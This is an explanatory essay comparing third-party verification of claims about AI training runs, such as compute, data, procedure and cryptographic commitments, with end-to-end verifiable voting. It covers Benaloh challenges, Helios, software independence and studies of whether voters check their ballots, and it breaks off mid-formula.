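# Checking claims about AI training runs when the checker's own computers may be compromised: the comparison with end-to-end verifiable voting

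## What would a third party check about a training run, and why compare it with an election?

Verifying AI training means trying to establish, from outside, whether a company's statements about how it trained a model are true. The company is the developer, and the verifier is a third party, such as a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government. (Technical papers call the developer the "prover", a word that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security.) Verification is difficult because nearly everything the verifier could inspect, from the chips to the logs, belongs to the developer. Elections pose a similar problem, and cryptographers have devised ways for voters to check the computers that handle their ballots. But election-security researchers doubt that those checks give much protection if attackers may also control the voters'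 and officials' own machines. Their doubt is also relevant to checking a training run by similar means.

### The training run

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called weights. At the start of training they are random. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, works out for each weight which way a small change would improve the prediction, and makes the changes. Then it takes the next batch. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a paper on checking such runs, writes one step as

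(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the weights after i steps, dᵢ for the next batch of data, and f for the training procedure. The optimizer state, sᵢ, determines how large the next change to the weights will be and includes the schedule of settings. The random seeds are part of sᵢ or dᵢ. A run applies f once per step, and after n steps θₙ is the finished model.

Each step starts from the result of the one before, so repeating step 500,000 requires the weights and optimizer state from just before it, along with the batch. Anyone who has these can in principle repeat that step alone. Developers save copies of the weights and optimizer state, called checkpoints, at intervals, mainly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Checkpoints are some of the best evidence a verifier could get.

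The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) illustrates the scale with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Outside estimates put the cost between $60 million and $120 million. One copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a hundred consecutive copies fill 81 terabytes. A run of this size is no longer large, as Baker and colleagues put frontier development near hundreds of thousands of chips already in early 2025.

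"The run" can also mean more than one stage of training. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then train it further, for instance by rewarding good answers. A claim about "the training" should make clear which stages it covers.

### What there is to check

A verifier may care about five sorts of claim. The examples are invented.

| Claim | What a developer might state | What would make it false |
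|---|---|---|
| Compute used | "Training took 8 × 10²⁴ operations." | A later stage of training that the total leaves out |
| Data used or excluded | "The model never saw material on nerve agents." | A single batch that contains some |
| Procedure followed | "We used this code and these settings throughout." | An unrecorded change halfway through |
| Tests run | "We tested this model for help with cyberattacks before release." | Tests on a different, tamer version |
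| No other large run | "We trained nothing else of this size." | Another run, in the same data centre or at a hidden one |

These claims depend on one another. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens (3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 6 × 405 billion). A developer that misstates the size of the model or the amount of data therefore misstates the compute as well, and a verifier who can establish the first two can estimate the third with little extra work.

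*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record about the training procedure: versions of the datasets, the training scripts, the software libraries, the batch size and random seeds, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the logs. The developer signs these statements and ties them to the exact file of the finished model. This stops anyone from attaching the statements to a different model, but it doesn't make them true.

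Claims that something did *not* happen are harder to check. A developer can show that it used a dataset by producing it, but to show that it left one out, it must account for everything that went in. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips over several months. The methods can therefore check a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data but may not be able to check a rule about all of it, because training on a little forbidden data takes only a little compute.

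Checking the claim that no other large run took place requires the same accounting across whole data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposal to put the accelerators in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guard processor that counts their operations. If the declared work explains all the computing those chips did, they had no capacity left for a secret run, but the developer could still have used chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are from checking that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever part the verifier checks less well, so even excellent evidence about the declared run may be of little use on its own.

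### What the claims rest on in December 2026

Claims about AI training runs mostly rest on the developer's word. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer successfully argues otherwise, and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission is reviewing that figure. Developers count the operations themselves. The law firm Steptoe explains that they should estimate the compute before a large run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. The text of the law, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, gives them two weeks to do so and requires them to supply the information that shows the model qualifies. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported, if it finds out about the model.

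Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when those powers took effect. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The threat of a fine gives developers a good reason to answer truthfully, but their replies are still their own accounts. Testing a finished model shows how it behaves, which is poor evidence of how much compute or what data went into it.

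The main new commitment in the United States is a voluntary accord that six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX) signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all three. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A more basic gap is that judging whether safety controls work is a different job from confirming the size of a training run or the contents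 of its data.

State laws go a little further. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), found no agreed standard for a rigorous outside audit of an AI company, and much disagreement over access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that a slowdown in development was real, which is close to the fifth claim in the table. Under that proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material but could not suppress findings for being unfavourable.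 Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought this conceded too much from the start. He also warned that an auditor given a million documents can be no better off than one given none.

Technical checks could in time reduce this dependence. As of June 2026, no technical method existed for checking claims about frontier training, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, listed evidence about training compute as one direction for future research.

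### Fixing a record without showing it

The proposals for such checks share a few cryptographic tools. They use these tools because the developer will not simply hand over its model weights and training data, which are valuable and, in the wrong hands, perhaps dangerous.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives an entirely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

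That is enough to build a commitment, a short published value that fixes some data in advance without revealing it. Suppose a developer wants to commit to its learning rate, the setting that scales each change to the weights, and has chosen 0.0003. It draws a long random number r, joins the two, and publishes the hash:

c = H(r ∥ 0.0003)

The sign ∥ means "joined end to end". Months later the developer *opens* the commitment by revealing r and 0.0003. The verifier hashes them and compares the result with c. The developer could pretend that the rate was 0.0001 only by finding a different random number that produced the same c, which is practically impossible. The random number also keeps the learning rate secret until the commitment is opened. Without it, a verifier could hash every plausible learning rate and see which one matched c.

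A training run has millions of items to commit to, and the developer can commit to all of them with a single hash by using a Merkle tree. With four batches of data, for example, the developer hashes each batch to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄), and publishes the root, H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄). If the verifier asks for batch 3, the developer hands over that batch, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier can then compute h₃, h₃₄ and the root, and check whether this root matches the published one. The developer has to send two hashes with the batch when there are four items, and only twenty when there are a million.

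Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer publish, before training begins,

H( H(architecture) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(initial weights) )

One short string then commits the developer to the model's design, every batch of data and the starting point. *OVIG* (2026) applies the same method to the run itself. The developer saves training states at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root over them after training. The protocol samples stretches of the run for inspection only after the root is published, when it is too late for the developer to swap in better-looking states for the chosen stretches.

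A developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without an independent witness, the developer could invent consistent commitments for computations that never took place.

A zero-knowledge proof deals with part of this. It convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to XGBoost, a method that builds models out of decision trees, gives the three properties that a proof of training needs:

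- *Completeness*: a developer that really trained the model on the committed dataset can produce a proof that passes.
- *Soundness*: a developer that can produce a passing proof must actually have a dataset from which the stated procedure yields that model.
- *Zero knowledge*: the proof leaks nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

The verifier does not have to redo the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has an auditor check a language model's training with a kind of proof in which the work of checking grows more slowly than the computation being checked. But a proof covers only the statement it is about, so a valid proof that one dataset produced one model does not show whether the developer also trained a second model.

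### The comparison with elections

In an election, too, outsiders have to accept a result from computers they do not control. They cannot check the result by reading everyone's ballot, because ballots are secret. Cryptographers address this with end-to-end verifiability, which lets people check, without trusting whoever runs the system, that it recorded each vote as the voter intended, stored it as cast and counted it as stored. The method uses familiar tools: commitments, published records, proofs about hidden data, and challengers who pick an item at random and demand evidence that a computer handled it correctly.

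All of this checking happens on computers, though. In the learning-rate example, the verifier hashed two numbers and compared the result with c. If an attacker has made the verifier's machine display "match" whatever the numbers are, the verifier is fooled even though the mathematics is sound. Election-security researchers raise this objection to voting systems in which voters and officials both rely on machines that an attacker may control. A verifier of a training run can perhaps keep its own laptop secure, but it can't secure the developer's accelerators, system software and logs, and most of its evidence will have passed through them. Does the cryptographers' way of checking still work if those systems are compromised?

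Nobody appears to have published an answer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) uses "end-to-end verifiable", but for a chain of proofs that would let a user confirm which model produced an output and which algorithm and dataset produced the model. It reported no known work that achieved the whole chain. The argument about compromised computers comes from research on voting, and the methods for checking training come from a separate literature, so the comparison has to combine the two.

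## How does end-to-end verifiable voting catch a cheating computer?

An election would be easy to check if votes did not have to be secret. Officials would publish every voter's name and vote, each voter would look up their own line, and anyone could add up the list. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, a guide for election officials and the public, start from this list and then have the authority encrypt each vote before publishing it beside the voter's name. That restores secrecy, but now voters can't read their own entries and nobody can simply add them up. End-to-end verifiable systems make up for this with three checks:

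- *Cast as intended*: the voter checks that the encrypted ballot contains the vote she chose.
- *Recorded as cast*: the voter checks that the same encrypted ballot appears on the public list.
- *Counted as recorded*: anyone checks that the announced result follows from the ballots on the list.

Suppose a voter, Alice, wants to vote for Adams and against Brown on a computer at her polling station. Somebody may have altered the computer's software.

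### Encrypting one vote

Benaloh (2006), in *Simple Verifiable Elections*, uses a standard method called ElGamal encryption. The officials publish a prime number p and a number g. They choose a secret number s and publish z = gˢ mod p, where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. To encrypt a vote M, the computer picks a random number r and forms the pair

(x, y) = (M·zʳ mod p, gʳ mod p)

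Take p = 23, g = 5 and s = 6, so that z = 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. Let 2 stand for Adams and 3 for Brown. If the computer picks r = 3, then zʳ is 6 and gʳ is 10. A vote for Adams becomes (12, 10), and a vote for Brown would become (18, 10). To decrypt (12, 10), the officials use s to compute yˢ = 10⁶ mod 23 = 6, and divide 12 by 6 to get 2, which is Adams.

The random number makes two encryptions of the same vote look different. With r = 7, a vote for Adams becomes (1, 17). The randomness stops people from testing guesses against the published entry, as it does with the committed learning rate. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, because with p = 23 anyone could find s by trying every possibility.

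Alice sees "Adams" on the screen and (18, 10) on her receipt. She can't tell from those numbers that the computer has encrypted a vote for Brown.

### Cast or challenge

She could encrypt the vote on her own phone, but the phone might have a virus, and somebody could stand over her while she used it. Benaloh's solution was to let anyone test the official device by separating the making of a ballot from the casting of it. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, gives the full procedure, which in outline is this:

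1. Alice makes her selections, and the device encrypts them with a fresh random number r.
2. The device prints the encrypted ballot, or a hash of it, on a paper receipt. This is its commitment.
3. The device asks Alice whether to cast this ballot.
4. If she answers yes, the device signs the encrypted ballot and writes it to a card. A poll worker records it under her name.
5. If she answers no, the device prints the vote and r. That ballot no longer counts, and Alice starts again.

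Alice makes the challenge by answering "no". She can then take the receipt home and have any other computer redo the encryption from the vote and r.

If the device has printed (18, 10), it can't answer a challenge without exposing its cheating. The second number means that r must be 3, the only exponent from 1 to 22 that turns 5 into 10. With r = 3, the first number can only stand for Brown. If the device prints "Adams, r = 3", another computer will calculate (12, 10) and find that the receipt doesn't match. If it prints "Brown, r = 3", the arithmetic works, but Alice knows that she chose Adams.

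Nobody has opened the ballot that Alice finally casts, so, as *OpenVoting* (2019) points out, a challenge can't show her that her own vote was entered correctly. She learns how the device treated a different ballot, which is evidence about the one she cast only if the device couldn't tell the two apart.

### Why the order matters

The device must print a commitment to the encrypted vote before it asks the voter whether to cast or challenge. Otherwise, altered software could encrypt correctly after every "challenge" and switch the vote after every "cast", and no number of challenges would detect it. OVIG, the protocol for checking training runs, likewise requires the developer to commit before the material to be inspected is chosen.

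A hint about whether a voter will challenge the device can be nearly as useful to an attacker as knowing for certain. Benaloh's device therefore has no remote connection and receives no information about who is using it. He found one remaining leak. Poll workers hand each voter a card that determines which ballot the device displays, and a dishonest poll worker could mark the cards of people who seemed unlikely to challenge. To swing a large election this way, many poll workers would have to collude with a manufacturer, and many people would end up holding incriminating cards.

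The order also has to protect Alice from people who want to buy or force her vote. A system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) notes that this requirement is in tension with the cast-as-intended check, which has to convince Alice of what her ballot contains. Discarding every opened ballot removes most of the conflict, because only the receipts from discarded ballots reveal a vote.

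Benaloh noticed that a coercer could get around this by telling Alice to make a ballot for Brown, cast it if the encrypted number is odd, and otherwise challenge it and bring back the receipt. If she secretly made a ballot for Adams and the number was even, she couldn't challenge it as instructed without exposing herself. Benaloh calculated that a coercer could always arrange at least a 25 percent chance of catching a disobedient voter. His remedy was to print the commitment behind a screen. The device still commits first, but Alice can't read the number until she has decided whether to cast or challenge the ballot, so she can't base her decision on it.

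### From the public list to the result

Alice's receipt doubles as a tracking code. After voting, she looks for it on the public list or asks a party or newspaper she trusts to check for her. If her ballot is missing or different, she can show her paper receipt as evidence. Newer designs keep this step, including VoteSecure, a toolkit for remote voting that Kiniry and Zimmerman helped build.

The officials can't decrypt the ballot beside Alice's name without learning how she voted, so they first break the link between names and ballots with a shuffle. Whoever performs it takes the encrypted ballots, changes the appearance of each one and puts them in a new order. Changing the appearance requires a new random number k but not the secret s:

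(x, y) → (x·zᵏ mod p, y·gᵏ mod p)

With k = 4, Alice's correctly encrypted ballot (12, 10) turns into (1, 17), which still decrypts to Adams. Several parties can shuffle in turn, and the officials then decrypt the final list.

A dishonest shuffler could replace some of the votes, so each shuffler has to publish a proof that the votes are unchanged. Let B be the list before the shuffle and B′ the list after it. In Benaloh's version, the shuffler makes about a hundred further shuffles of B and publishes them all. For each extra list, a random bit decides whether the shuffler must show how it came from B or how it corresponds to B′. If B and B′ contain different votes, an extra list can match only one of them, so the shuffler has to guess every bit in advance to avoid being caught. With a hundred lists, the chance of doing so is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Showing both connections for a single list would prove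 that B and B′ contain the same votes, but it would also reveal which ballot was Alice's.

The bits come from a hash of all the extra lists, so nobody has to trust a person to choose them. If the shuffler changes a list to suit the bits, the hash changes and so do the bits.

The officials must also prove that they decrypted correctly, without giving away s. In the method that Adida, in *Helios* (2008), describes, they pick a random number w and publish a = gʷ and b = yʷ. They receive a random number c, which again can come from a hash, and answer with t = w + s·c. Anyone can then check, mod p, that

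gᵗ = a·zᶜ and yᵗ = b·(x/M)ᶜ

Except with a tiny probability, both equations hold only if the officials decrypted the ballot with the same s that produced the public number z. Because w is secret, t reveals nothing about s. Some systems skip the shuffle and instead add up the encrypted votes, then prove that the total is right.

All this evidence is public and permanent, so one competent auditor can expose a false count even weeks later. But the cast-as-intended check only works if somebody challenges the device while people are voting.

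### Helios in use

Adida built Helios to run these checks in an ordinary web browser. The browser encrypts the vote and displays a hash, and the voter then either audits the ballot or seals it. Voters log in only after sealing, which makes it harder for a corrupt server to target particular people. In a test with 500 voters and two questions, proving the shuffle correct took three hours on a cheap rented server, and a complete audit took four.

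Helios is for clubs, student governments and similar groups in which coercion isn't a serious worry. Its "Coerce Me!" button gives a voter proof of how she voted, to make clear that online voting can't prevent coercion. Adida also admitted that a corrupt Helios server, which holds everyone's passwords, could cast ballots for people who hadn't voted. The proofs of the count would all still pass, and only someone who checked the public list and found a ballot cast in their name would notice.

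The checks in end-to-end verifiable voting can show that a result is right, but they can't guarantee that there will be a result. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) first elected its officers with Helios in 2010, and turnout was about 50 percent higher than by post, as Benaloh, Quisquater and Vaudenay reported. In 2025 it had to void an election, although nobody had cheated and the mathematics had worked as designed. Decryption required all three trustees' parts of the key, and one trustee lost his, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. IACR (2025) ran the vote again from 21 November to 20 December, with a key that any two of the three trustees could use.

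### Software independence

End-to-end verifiable voting systems try to achieve what Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call software independence. A voting system is software-independent if, whenever an unnoticed fault or alteration in its software changes the election outcome, there is some way to detect the change.

*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) offers a thought experiment in which you can secretly replace any of a voting system's software with your own. If you could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Rivest thought it effectively impossible to show that complex voting software is free of errors, and he preferred the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Paper ballots that people can recount also meet the definition of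 software independence.

The strong form of software independence also requires that officials can correct a detected wrong outcome without rerunning the election. Rivest counted most of the cryptographic systems of the time as strongly software-independent, partly because a voter who catches a device cheating can vote again. That helps the voter who challenged, but the device may be caught only late in the day, after thousands of people have used it. Some of their ballots on the public list then encrypt the wrong candidate, and nothing on the list reveals which ones. Unless the system also keeps some other record of what those voters wanted, officials may have to hold the election again.

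Software independence describes what a system lets people check, so a system can have it even if nobody does the checking. In *Software Independence Revisited*, Rivest and Virza endorse Stark and Wagner's formula that evidence equals auditability plus auditing. Rivest's definition requires only that detection be likely enough when voters are alert, and for the cast-or-challenge check we can say how likely it is.

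### How many challenges are enough?

Suppose that a device alters a share f of the ballots it encrypts, at random, and that people challenge n of them. Each challenge misses the cheating with probability 1 − f, and all n miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching the device at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the device alters 1 percent of ballots and faces 300 challenges, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

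| Share of ballots altered | Challenges for a 95% chance of detection | Challenges for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the number of voters. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) makes the same point about a similar test for machines that print ballots. For a given rate of cheating, 300 challenges give the same chance of detection in a town of 10,000 voters, where they are 3 percent of the ballots, as in a country of 10 million, where they are 0.003 percent. This is why a few challengers seem to protect everyone. If the device can't distinguish Alice from her neighbour, who never challenges, it can't choose to cheat only the neighbour.

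Close elections are harder to protect. Benaloh estimated that if people challenge 1 percent of ballots, a device is very unlikely to alter more than a few hundred without being caught. That is plenty of protection when 100 million people vote. But in an election decided by 20 votes, switching 11 would change the winner, and the device would escape detection about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹¹).

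These figures also depend on how people behave and what equipment they use. Challenges must be unpredictable. *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* (2023) treats the check as a game in which the voter chooses which attempt to cast and the device chooses which attempt to cheat on. The device wins if the two coincide. If voters habitually challenged once and then cast, software that altered only second attempts would win every time. *OpenVoting* adds that voters who rarely challenge are exposed to targeted cheating if an attacker can guess which candidate they will choose.

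The results of the challenges must also be independent, because the formula multiplies 1 − f by itself once for each challenge. If one flaw hides the cheating from all 300 challengers, they are no more likely to catch it than a single challenger.

A failed challenge exposes cheating only if someone believes the voter who reports it. If the device alters 1 percent of ballots and voters make 300 challenges, three will fail on average. If the device prints "Brown, r = 3" each time, officials will hear from three people who say they pressed "Adams" and 297 who had no trouble. Those three may have pressed the wrong button, or may be lying to discredit the election. Benaloh and Rivest's guide calls for dispute resolution, a procedure that lets an outsider decide who is right. It suggests having testers cast dummy votes in public, where observers can record what they press. The device must not be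 able to tell these testers from ordinary voters.

Finally, the computer that redoes the encryption has to give correct results. The calculation raises 300-digit numbers to large powers, which few people can do by hand, so Alice relies on a program to check whether the receipt matches. Benaloh and colleagues reply that anyone can write such a program, that voters can use several from sources they trust, and that even one checker can overturn a result by producing specific evidence of an error. They require only that enough of the checks run on sound code, so enough challengers must have a computer that the attacker hasn't reached.

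## Why do the checks fail when voters' and officials' computers may be hacked?

A few hundred challengers can protect a whole electorate if their own computers are sound and officials act on what they find. Many election-security researchers think a public election over the internet can't rely on either condition. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, made the case in December 2025 in *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In January 2026 he and 20 colleagues published a joint statement, CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. Rivest, who helped define software independence and write the public guide to end-to-end verifiability, also signed it.

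Both texts respond to VoteSecure, which the company Free & Fair developed for the Mobile Voting Foundation of Bradley Tusk, an advocate of voting by phone. But their argument applies to every known system for end-to-end verifiable voting over the internet.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the two texts argue as follows. The label after each premise shows what it is about.

1. A voter can't check an encrypted ballot by hand. She needs an app, and malware on the device that runs it can make the app report a match whatever the ballot contains. *(Devices)*
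2. The app therefore protects her only if she runs it on a different device from the one she votes on, and very few voters will go to that trouble. *(People)*
3. The check must not leave her with proof of how she voted, or people could buy votes on a large scale. The best known methods that meet this condition let voters check only ballots that they then discard. *(Cryptography)*
4. Most voters find it strange to check one ballot and cast another, which makes them even less likely to check. *(People)*
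5. A voter who does catch the system cheating can't prove it to election officials. *(Procedure)*
6. Officials can't cancel an election because of unproven complaints, since any organised group could then cancel one by lying. *(Procedure)*

*Conclusion:* a cheating system can change the votes of everyone who doesn't check, and the people who do check can't stop it.

The conclusion holds even if nobody can break the encryption. It depends on two claims together, that few people check and that their complaints prove nothing. If nearly everybody checked on a device that hadn't been hacked, each voter could correct her own ballot, and it would hardly matter that she couldn't prove anything. If complaints were proof, a few hundred of them would protect everyone else.

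### Server, phone and county office

According to the joint statement, malware could change votes on the server that collects the ballots, on the voter's phone, or on the computers at the county election office. End-to-end verifiability protects some of these better than others.

End-to-end verifiable voting works best against a hacked server. The tracking codes expose missing or replaced ballots, and the public proofs expose later changes. Anyone can check those proofs on a computer they choose. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) points out that a failed check of this kind causes no dispute, because everyone who runs it on the public data gets the same answer.

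That protection assumes a sound protocol. In January 2026 Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira described a "clash attack" on VoteSecure, in which two people who voted the same way are led to check the same ballot, so the attacker can steal the other one. The developers generally respond to reports of flaws by saying that they fix them. Kiniry and Zimmerman report in *An open engine for checking ballots* that independent researchers found three issues in the first releases, and that versions 1.1 and 1.1.1 corrected them. No version has yet been used in a public election. Fixing flaws is a good answer to criticism of the protocol, and open code makes such errors easier to find, but the six premises would hold even for a protocol with no errors.

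A hacked phone can change a vote earlier, when encrypting it. If the voter taps "Adams" and the phone encrypts a vote for Brown, that vote will pass unchanged through the public list, the shuffle and the count. Only the cast-as-intended check can reveal the switch, and if the checking app is on the same phone, the malware controls that too.

VoteSecure's developers therefore want voters to check on a second device, which, in Kiniry and Zimmerman's words, "gives the voter an independent view". The view is independent only if the attacker has not reached both devices. An attacker who can infect one of a person's devices may also be able to infect the other, and both would then show the same false result, which is called a common-mode failure.

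Appel found that VoteSecure's threat model, the document that lists the attacks its designers considered, marks a hacked voter device "Out of Scope". Kiniry and Zimmerman reply that VoteSecure is only one component, and that the company building the complete voting system must supply the apps, keep the checker independent and plan for compromised devices. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, and Free & Fair is open about offering a protocol and a library of code, not a voting system. But assigning the problem to another company does not help solve it, because no company knows how to keep malware off millions of privately owned phones.

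Malware in the county office can change votes in places where officials print the ballots that arrive over the internet and feed them into the usual scanners. VoteSecure's evidence covers the ballots only until they are decrypted, and VoteSecure then hands the anonymous votes to the surrounding system. If malware alters the votes on their way to the printer, all the cryptographic proofs still pass, and a hand recount of the paper only confirms the altered votes. This gap looks easier to close than the one in the phone, because observers can compare the printed ballots with the decrypted votes if officials publish them.

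### How many voters check?

Appel's evidence about voters comes from polling stations with ballot-marking devices. The voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen, the device prints a completed paper ballot, and she carries it to a scanner. She only has to read the ballot to check it, but Appel writes that 93 percent of voters don't look carefully enough to notice a changed vote. He asks how many would then use a second computer to check their votes.

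The figure appears to come from a 2019 experiment by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, described in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* They set up mock polling stations in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines modified to change one race on every printed ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy the machines were to use. Among the 91 who voted without extra prompting, 40 percent looked at the printout for at least two seconds, 7.8 percent correctly identified the change in a survey afterwards, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker. University of Michigan's *Not enough voters detecting ballot errors and potential hacks, study finds* (2020) summed this up as voters missing over 93 percent of errors.

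The 93 percent who reported nothing include some who had looked at the paper. The other 6.6 percent are only six people, so the true reporting rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 14 percent.

*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) cites observations of voters at a Tennessee polling place during a 2018 election. Half the voters didn't look at their printed ballots at all, even though they had been told to. The others looked for an average of four seconds at ballots with at least eighteen choices.

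People can do much better. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, ran a mock election with 108 participants and concluded that most voters can spot changes, but most don't try. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants had to compare the printout with a list of the candidates they had been told to choose, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

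How officials ask voters to check their ballots makes a big difference. A sign that Bernhard and colleagues put up telling people to check had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. When a poll worker spoke to voters after the ballot had printed, an average of 14 percent reported the change to their ballot. When voters also carried a written list of candidates and the poll worker asked whether they had reviewed each choice, 18 of 21 reported it. Voters at home on their phones have no poll worker to prompt them.

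Internet elections provide more direct figures. *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn't Alert* (Hilt, Mack and colleagues, 2026) cites checking rates of 10 percent in Estonia and 25 percent in an election of the German association for computer science. In both, voters check by looking at their cast ballot on a second device, which is simpler than cast-or-challenge. *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*, also by Hilt, Mack and colleagues, reports that user studies have found cast-or-challenge hard to understand and less usable than the alternatives.

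In a radio interview that Appel quotes, Tusk answered that his foundation had built a way for a voter to check her ballot by typing a code into another device, which shows it to her. As Appel says, building a check doesn't show that voters will use it.

Yet a low checking rate alone doesn't make the checks fail. If 10,000 people vote and 10 percent of them check, there are 1,000 checks. Malware that alters 1 percent of ballots will then alter about ten of the checked ones. By the formula for challenges, the chance that it avoids every check is less than 1 in 20,000. Whether the checks succeed then depends on what those ten voters do next and what officials can do in response.

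### Noticing and reporting

The ten may not report anything. Hilt and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), asked 437 people to vote in two simulated online elections and tampered with the second. Some participants saw a ballot on the checking website that was not the one they had cast. For others, the voting site left out the check and displayed a message that it had already been done. One group used materials modelled on those of the German computer scientists' election. The other groups had clearer instructions and a button for reporting problems, and some of these groups also had a step-by-step guide to when and how to report.

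| Materials | Noticed altered ballot | Reported it | Noticed missing check | Reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real election | 62% | 8% | 26% | 3% |
| Improved, no guide | 77% | 59% | 42% | 21% |
| Improved, with guide | 75% | 68% | 70% | 59% |

Of the 45 people with the original materials who noticed something but didn't report it, 22 attributed it to an innocent cause such as their own mistake, and 12 didn't know that they could report it or how. They would have had to look for that information in a list of frequently asked questions.

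This experiment is the best evidence that officials can weaken the premises about people. A sheet of instructions raised reports of a missing check from 21 to 59 percent. But the participants were paid volunteers, who probably checked more often than ordinary voters would, and the attacker did not try to intercept their reports.

### When should a voter challenge?

Voters who use cast-or-challenge must also decide when to challenge. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague analysed this choice as a game against a corrupt device and concluded that the voter has no "natural" rational strategy. If they are right, officials have no sensible advice to give voters. *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* observes that this would undermine the whole idea of cast-or-challenge.

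If the voter follows any fixed pattern, the device can predict which ballot she will cast and alter it without being caught. For example, if she always challenges once and then casts, it can alter her second ballot, and if she always casts her first, it can alter that one.

*Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* argues that simple rational strategies do exist. An invented example shows how chance can help. The voter casts her first ballot with probability q, and otherwise challenges it and casts the second. The attacker gains 1 if the device alters a ballot that she casts, and loses c if she catches it. On average, altering the first ballot is worth q − c(1 − q) to the attacker, and altering the second is worth 1 − q. The first value rises with q and the second falls, so the voter limits the attacker most by making them equal:

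q = (1 + c) / (2 + c)

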